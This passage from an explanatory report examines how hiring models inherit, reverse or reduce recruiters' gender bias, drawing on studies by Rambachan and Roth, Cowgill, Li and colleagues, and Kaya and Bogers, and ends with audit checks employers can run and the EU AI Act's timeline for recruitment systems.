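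The procedure starts with $\lambda = 0$, trains a classifier and compares its acceptance rates. If the classifier accepts too few women, the procedure increases $\lambda$, recalculates the weights and retrains. At $\lambda = 0.4$, an accepted woman has a weight of 0.60 and a rejected woman 0.40, while the weights for men are reversed. Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of CVs. They leave the labels unchanged partly because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

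How well the correction works depends on whether its assumptions are true. If women in the archive deserved a higher acceptance rate than men, equalising the rates would leave them underrated. If the recruiters penalised only mothers, applying the same correction to all women would overrate those without children and leave mothers at a disadvantage.

### Do gender-blind methods discriminate through proxies?

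Many fairness methods use gender during training but not when they score new applicants, partly because the law restricts decisions that openly depend on gender. Lipton and colleagues object that these methods must rely on proxies for gender. In their example, several women with at least 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have had, because their hair was short.

They found a similar effect in real applications from about 9,000 people to a computer science master's programme at a US university. Men and women were admitted at almost equal rates, so the researchers introduced bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. A gender-blind fairness method then raised the selection ratio from 0.714 to 0.776, the highest the method could reach. It also reversed 43 admissions, including those of five women whose applications resembled men's. *Algorithmic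 Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a method could favour applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning.

The objection is strongest when the labels are accurate. In the hair-length example, past hiring depended only on experience, and the women had less of it, so the method could equalise the rates only by giving credit for something irrelevant. When the labels are biased and the men and women are equally qualified, a proxy affects the scores even without a constraint. In the earlier single-cue example, the model scored female-coded CVs 0.054 lower than equally good male-coded ones. A constraint that equalises men's and women's average scores would remove this difference without giving female-coded CVs a bonus.

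Some women with male-coded CVs would lose places as a result, but only because they had escaped part of the penalty that other women received. This may explain some of the five reversed admissions. The method could also have overcorrected, since it aims for equal rates whatever the cause of the difference.

A fairness constraint can seem to make a classifier less accurate when the test uses biased labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* instead measures accuracy against the correct decisions, and by that measure a constraint can improve it. This answers only part of the objection, because the proof allows the classifier to use gender or infer it from the other data.

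Lipton and colleagues prefer to use gender openly and set separate cutoffs for men and women, which preserves the ranking within each gender. In the admissions data, separate cutoffs raised the selection ratio to 0.783 with the same accuracy as the gender-blind method, and to about 1 with less than one percentage point of accuracy lost. They acknowledge that the legality of such a policy is disputed.

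Separate cutoffs for men and women don't fix a ranking that is biased within each gender. If a model identifies gender perfectly and deducts 0.10 from every woman, a cutoff 0.10 lower for women restores the correct decisions. But if it relies on a cue that is right 77% of the time, it scores a woman with a female-coded CV 0.054 below an equally qualified woman with a male-coded one. Lowering the cutoff for women doesn't remove this gap, because both women face the same cutoff.

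## How far do these findings carry over to real hiring?

In the FairCVdb experiments, every applicant has a score, and the researchers lowered the women's scores by a known amount. Real archives are less complete because an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. A prejudiced recruiter therefore also determines which applicants have a performance record. Models trained on the same recruiter's archive can penalise women or even favour them, depending on which records developers use as labels.

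### When a biased recruiter leads to a model that favours women

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) examines the common claim that a model trained on biased decisions must be biased too. Its main example is police searches, but it extends the analysis to hiring. There it assumes the recruiter requires more of women than of men and knows something useful about applicants that the archive doesn't record.

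Suppose 200 men and 200 women have equivalent CVs. After meeting them, the recruiter knows each person's chance of doing well in the job, which is 90%, 70%, 50% or 30%, with 50 men and 50 women at each level. The recruiter hires men with a chance of at least 50% but women only with a chance of at least 70%. This gives 150 men, of whom 105 do well, and 100 women, of whom 80 do well. A developer could train three different models on this archive:

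| What the model predicts | Applicants in the training data | Prediction for men | Prediction for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter hires the applicant | All | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The applicant does well in the job | Only those hired | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| The recruiter hires the applicant, who then does well | All | 0.525 | 0.40 |

The correct prediction of success is 0.60 for everyone. The model that predicts the recruiter's decisions reproduces the recruiter's prejudice against women. The model trained only on people the recruiter hired favours women instead, because the recruiter held women to a higher standard and hired only the strongest. The model has no data on what set these women apart from those who were rejected, so it predicts the hired women's success rate for every woman with the same CV. The last model counts every rejected applicant as a failure, so it also reproduces the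 prejudice.

Rambachan and Roth prove the general result. Let the recruiter's cutoff be $c$ for men and $c + \tau$ for women, where $\tau$ measures the prejudice. For women with CV $x$, the model trained on hired applicants predicts

$$E[Y \mid x, \text{hired}] = \mu(x) + E[U \mid x,\; U \ge c + \tau - \mu(x)]$$

Here $Y$ is success in the job, $\mu(x)$ is the average success of all women with that CV, and $U$ is what the recruiter knows about an applicant beyond the CV. A larger $\tau$ raises the minimum $U$ required of women, so the prediction for women rises or stays the same as the prejudice grows. The prediction for men doesn't change. The result also holds if the recruiter's estimates contain random errors of a fairly general kind.

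A model that reverses the bias is not necessarily accurate. In the example, it overestimates men's success by 0.10 and women's by 0.20.

Rambachan and Roth also tested the theory on New York police records covering more than 350,000 searches. They discarded some of the searches to create versions of the records with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, a model trained to predict who was carrying contraband, using only people the police had searched, put fewer African Americans in the riskier half. The models for the other two rows of the table put more African Americans in that half as the bias grew.

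The reversal depends on measuring success fairly. If supervisors fail to record one in eight of the women's successes, the women's success rate in the archive falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and their advantage disappears. If supervisors miss one in four, predictions for women fall to 0.60, below those for men.

The model must also be able to infer gender. With a cue that identifies gender correctly 77% of the time and is unrelated to success, the average advantage for women in the example shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.03. Rambachan and Roth show that when a model can only partly infer group membership, more prejudice can even move the gap in the opposite direction.

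Many real hiring systems resemble the models that inherit bias in the synthetic experiments. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers reporting that developers commonly train hiring algorithms to predict human decisions. The risk of inheriting bias therefore applies most directly to models trained on recruiters' scores, callbacks or hiring decisions.

### How inconsistent recruiters can help a model

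Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a CV screening model with labels like those in the table's last row. Only applicants who received a job offer counted as successes. Everyone else counted as a failure, including those the company never interviewed. Rambachan and Roth's result implies that such a model should inherit the recruiters' bias, but in a field experiment the model found good applicants whom the recruiters would have rejected.

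Cowgill's explanation is that the recruiters were inconsistent. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of applicant for one interview. The stronger type passes the interview 60% of the time and the weaker type 30%. The recruiter prefers the weaker type but sometimes chooses the stronger one because of mood or chance. The model learns how often each type ends up with an offer, then always selects the type with the higher rate.

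| How often the recruiter picks the stronger type | Offer rate, stronger type | Offer rate, weaker type | Model's choice | Recruiter's pass rate | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.30 | Weaker | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 0.12 | 0.24 | Weaker | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 0.24 | 0.18 | Stronger | 42% | 60% |

If the recruiter picks the stronger type with probability $q$, and the pass rates are $p_1$ for the stronger type and $p_0$ for the weaker, the model chooses correctly when

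$$q\,p_1 > (1-q)\,p_0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}$$

In this example, the model can do more harm than the recruiter below a threshold of one third, because it removes the lucky exceptions that gave stronger applicants a chance. Above that threshold, the exceptions give the model enough evidence to overcome the recruiter's preference.

The larger the difference in ability, the less inconsistent the recruiter has to be for the model to pick the stronger candidate. If the two types are equally good, the threshold is one half, so even a recruiter who picks the man 51% of the time would lead the model to pick the man every time. Inconsistency can therefore help women who are clearly stronger than the men a recruiter prefers, but not a woman like Maria, who is exactly as good as Peter. Cowgill's result is consistent with the FairCVdb experiments, in which men and women are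 equally qualified on average.

The field experiment took place at a large company hiring software engineers in one location. Its model had learned from several hundred thousand applications made over the previous four years. The inputs were education, work history, skills and the words in the CV, generally without names or demographic data. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The experiment randomly assigned each of the 800, with equal odds, to an automatic interview or the usual human screening. The interviewers and applicants didn't know about the experiment.

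The recruiters would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway, and the automatic interviews added another 30%. Of these extra applicants, 37% passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants chosen by both the model and the recruiters, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by how much code they added and deleted.

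Cowgill reports that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. The largest gains came from applicants whom recruiters rarely chose but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts.

The experiment only added interviews. If the company had replaced its recruiters with the model, it would have lost the applicants only the recruiters would have chosen, and some of them might have been women. The label also depended on the judgement of the company's interviewers. Cowgill's theory shows that if interviewers mark a group down heavily enough, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters will remove the bias.

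### Choosing applicants to learn about them

A model learns about unusual applicants from recruiters' inconsistency only by accident. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested an algorithm that deliberately seeks out such applicants. The study used 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. The models learned from applications made in 2016 and 2017, then chose whom to interview among 39,947 later applicants. This was a simulation on past data, so the models did not affect anyone's chances.

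Both of their models predicted whether an applicant would be hired after an interview, and both learned only from people the firm had interviewed. One ranked applicants by this prediction alone. The other added a bonus for unfamiliar applicants:

$$\text{score} = \hat{E}[Y \mid X] + 1.96\,B(X)$$

Here $\hat{E}[Y \mid X]$ is the predicted chance of being hired, and $B(X)$ is a bonus that is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. The score is therefore an optimistic estimate, near the top of the range the data allows. The bonus shrinks as the training data includes results for more applicants of the same kind.

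| Who chose the interviewees | Women | Black or Hispanic applicants | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 34% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model using predictions alone | 41% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with a bonus for unfamiliar applicants | 38% | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants they chose. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' results from similar people who were interviewed. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had rejected applicants for good reasons that the data didn't record. To check this, the researchers compared strict and lenient recruiters, since the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random. The applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had little useful information beyond the data.

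The same finding makes Rambachan and Roth's mechanism an unlikely explanation for the rise in women's share, since that mechanism requires recruiters to act on useful hidden information. The recruiters may not have penalised women, because women made up 34% of both applicants and interviewees. The study therefore shows that a model trained on hiring outcomes can select more women than recruiters do, but it doesn't show that the model corrected a gender penalty.

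However, training on outcomes doesn't always prevent bias. The model that used predictions alone cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. Rambachan and Roth's theorem describes how a model's predictions change as recruiters become more prejudiced, but it doesn't guarantee that any group will be treated well.

### Recruiters working with a model

In many companies, a model suggests candidates and a person decides whom to contact. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied this arrangement at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a model has first shown them a list of 100 suggested candidates, which they can use or skip.

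The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months. For each month, the researchers took the rate at which women were contacted or suggested and divided it by the rate for men. They used first names to infer the gender of people who hadn't stated it.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Model's top suggestions, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
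| Recruiters who checked the suggestions, all contacts | 0.854 |
| Their contacts from the suggested list | 0.791 |
| Their contacts from searches afterwards | 0.876 |

The most balanced results came from searches that recruiters made after looking at the model's suggestions. But recruiters decided for each job whether to check the suggestions, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill. The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may therefore reflect differences between the jobs as well as the effect of checking the suggestions.

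The ratios compare men and women in the whole database without adjusting for qualifications, so the ratio of 0.699 doesn't show that the model ranked women below equally qualified men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned a bias from the years when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs. That would be a real-world example of a model learning from biased choices, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

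Human review doesn't always correct a model. In Cowgill's experiment, recruiters who didn't know the model's choice agreed with it on 60% of applications, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. When they knew its choice, they agreed on 85%. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people assess candidates with simulated AI models that favoured some racial groups. They concluded that biased recommendations limit people's independence.

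Following a model can also reduce bias if the model is fairer than the people using it. In a field experiment, Avery and co-authors found that showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in the evaluators' assessments. More women also completed their applications when they knew AI would assess them.

### What the synthetic experiments simplify

FairCVdb applies the same penalty to every woman, whereas real recruiters may penalise women in some jobs and favour them in others. At Jobindex, women were contacted at 0.37 times the rate of men in telecommunications, 0.73 times in childcare and 3.19 times in hairdressing and personal care. Qualifications may explain part of this variation. But CVs reveal an applicant's occupation, so a model trained on many jobs could learn a different gender gap for each. The average gap would then be smaller than in FairCVdb, while the gaps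 in some jobs could be larger.

FairCVdb also has equal numbers of men and women, but 85% of the Jobindex CVs in plumbing and sheet metal work belong to men, and 88% of those for medical secretaries belong to women. In the earlier example with a cue that is right 77% of the time, reducing women's share of applicants from 50% to 15% lowers the average gap under squared error from 0.029 to 0.017. A female-coded CV is then more likely to belong to a man, so the cue is weaker evidence of gender. But if a model learns from many occupations at once, the occupation becomes a strong cue and can widen the gap.

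The competencies in FairCVdb almost completely determine the unbiased score. Real data is much less informative. Li and colleagues' model ranked a hired interviewee above an unsuccessful one only 64% of the time. This unpredictability makes a gender penalty harder to detect in a small archive. In the earlier example with 1,000 CVs, the difference between female-coded and male-coded CVs was about eight times its standard error. If scores varied three times as much for other reasons, the same difference would be less than three times its standard error, and a model designed to ignore weak patterns might miss it. A large archive would make the penalty detectable despite this variation. If competencies missing from the data differ between men and women, the learned gap can be larger or smaller than the recruiter's penalty.

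Using web biographies instead of CVs probably exaggerates the effect of explicit gender cues, because third-person biographies repeat "he" or "she" and CVs contain few pronouns. The results for scrubbed biographies may be closer to real screening, since Parasurama and Sedoc found a similar amount of gender leakage in real CVs after removing names, gendered words and hobbies.

Hiding gender may be harder in real CVs, however, because the remaining cues are spread over thousands of words. It may also remove more information about merit, because the same words can reveal gender and describe the applicant's work. FairCVdb's biographies contain almost no information about merit apart from the applicant's sector.

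### A dataset based on donated CVs

The synthetic CVs that Saldivar and colleagues created for FINDHR, a European research project on discrimination in hiring, address some of these limits. The researchers collected 1,211 CVs from volunteers in Europe between June 2023 and May 2024 and used 948 of them. They removed personal details, translated the text into English where necessary and split it into education, work experience and skills.

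To create a CV, a program starts with a job sector, a number of years of experience and a personal characteristic, such as being a woman. It then works in four steps:

1. It finds donated CVs that match this description and stops if there are not more than 20.
2. It uses them to decide how many entries each section should have.
3. It combines related degrees and jobs from different people in a plausible order and replaces the names of universities and employers.
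4. It adds skills that commonly accompany those degrees and jobs.

The program also rejects CVs that resemble a donor's too closely. A research assistant then rated 2,218 CVs for coherence, and the researchers kept the 1,730 that scored at least four out of five. When 300 online workers tried to tell real CVs from synthetic ones, they were right only 53% of the time.

These CVs have realistic careers in which education, jobs and skills fit together, whereas FairCVdb's profiles can contradict their biographies. The CVs also cover characteristics that FairCVdb lacks, including age, being LGBTQ+ and feeling foreign in one's country of residence. Researchers can use these CVs to test whether a finished ranking system treats groups differently.

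The dataset is much less useful for studying how a model learns a gender penalty. Only 270 CVs were generated with a specified gender, half for men and half for women, and none combines gender with another personal characteristic. The CVs have no names, biographies or recruiter scores, so researchers would have to add scores and a penalty themselves. The coherence check also removed CVs with unusual careers, but Cowgill found the largest benefits among applicants with unusual backgrounds.

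### What an employer can check without unbiased scores

Accuracy on past decisions is a poor test of whether a screening model is biased, because a model that copies the recruiters' prejudice predicts those decisions better. In Cowgill's theory, a model trained on the decisions of biased but perfectly consistent recruiters fits them perfectly, and testing it on more of their decisions doesn't reveal the bias. The models that reduce bias most are less accurate on past decisions.

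Li and colleagues' data shows that accuracy can be misleading. A model trained to imitate recruiters ranked an interviewed applicant above a rejected one 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the model that predicted hiring. But among interviewees, a high score from the imitation model didn't predict who would be hired. When each model selected half of the interviewees, the firm had hired 7% of those chosen only by the imitation model and 17% of those chosen only by the hiring model.

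An employer can learn more by combining three checks that don't require unbiased scores:

| Check | What the employer needs | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio | Applicants' gender and the shortlist | Men and women advance at different rates | Whether bias or qualifications explain the difference |
| Cue swap | A way to score edited CVs | The changed words affect the score | The effect of cues left unchanged |
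| Probe | Applicants' gender and the model's internal numbers | The model has information about gender | Whether the score depends on that information |

Suppose a model has a selection ratio of 0.60 in men's favour, swapping names and pronouns changes nothing, and a probe identifies gender 75% of the time. The names and pronouns are probably not the cause, but proxies or real differences in qualifications could be. The employer should then compare men and women with similar education and experience who applied for the same job. If a gap remains, the employer can retrain the model without the suspected proxies and see whether the gap shrinks.

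A model can also penalise women and still produce a balanced shortlist. If the selection ratio is close to 1 but changing "she" to "he" in a CV raises its score, the women may be better qualified on average and still lose places because of their gender.

A model's weights don't show whether women would be better off without it. Cowgill proves that a model can give a characteristic a negative weight and still help people who have it, if recruiters penalised it more. For example, a model that deducts 0.03 from women's scores is biased, but replacing it with recruiters who deduct 0.10 would be worse for women. An employer should therefore run the same checks on its recruiters as on its model, where it can.

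The employer could gather new evidence by interviewing a random sample of applicants, including some with low scores, without telling the interviewers the scores. If women with low scores pass as often as men with higher scores, the model is probably underrating women. This costs more than the other checks, and the result can still be wrong if the interviewers are prejudiced too.

### Why an overall audit can miss bias in individual jobs

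Gender gaps in different jobs can cancel out when the results are combined. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for an engineering job, and the model selects 40 men and 20 women. For an administrative job with the same numbers of applicants, it selects 20 men and 40 women. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 1 across both jobs combined, but 0.50 within each job.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found adverse impact by race in some positions in a real hiring system. It covers about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, all assessed by algorithms from the hiring platform pymetrics. According to the researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, there was no adverse impact when they combined all the recommendations. When they examined each position separately, 10.62% of positions failed the four-fifths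 rule for Black applicants. These positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications.

Checking each job separately can also mislead, because small numbers produce large differences by chance. The firm that Li and colleagues studied received about 200 applications per opening and rejected 95% of them, which leaves about ten interviews. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the model picks ten people at random, any split other than five and five gives a ratio below 0.8, which happens about three-quarters of the time. An employer should therefore combine results from similar jobs, or from repeated openings for the same job, before drawing conclusions.

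### The position under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which brings duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed those duties for recruitment systems to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). EU law against sex discrimination in employment already applies.
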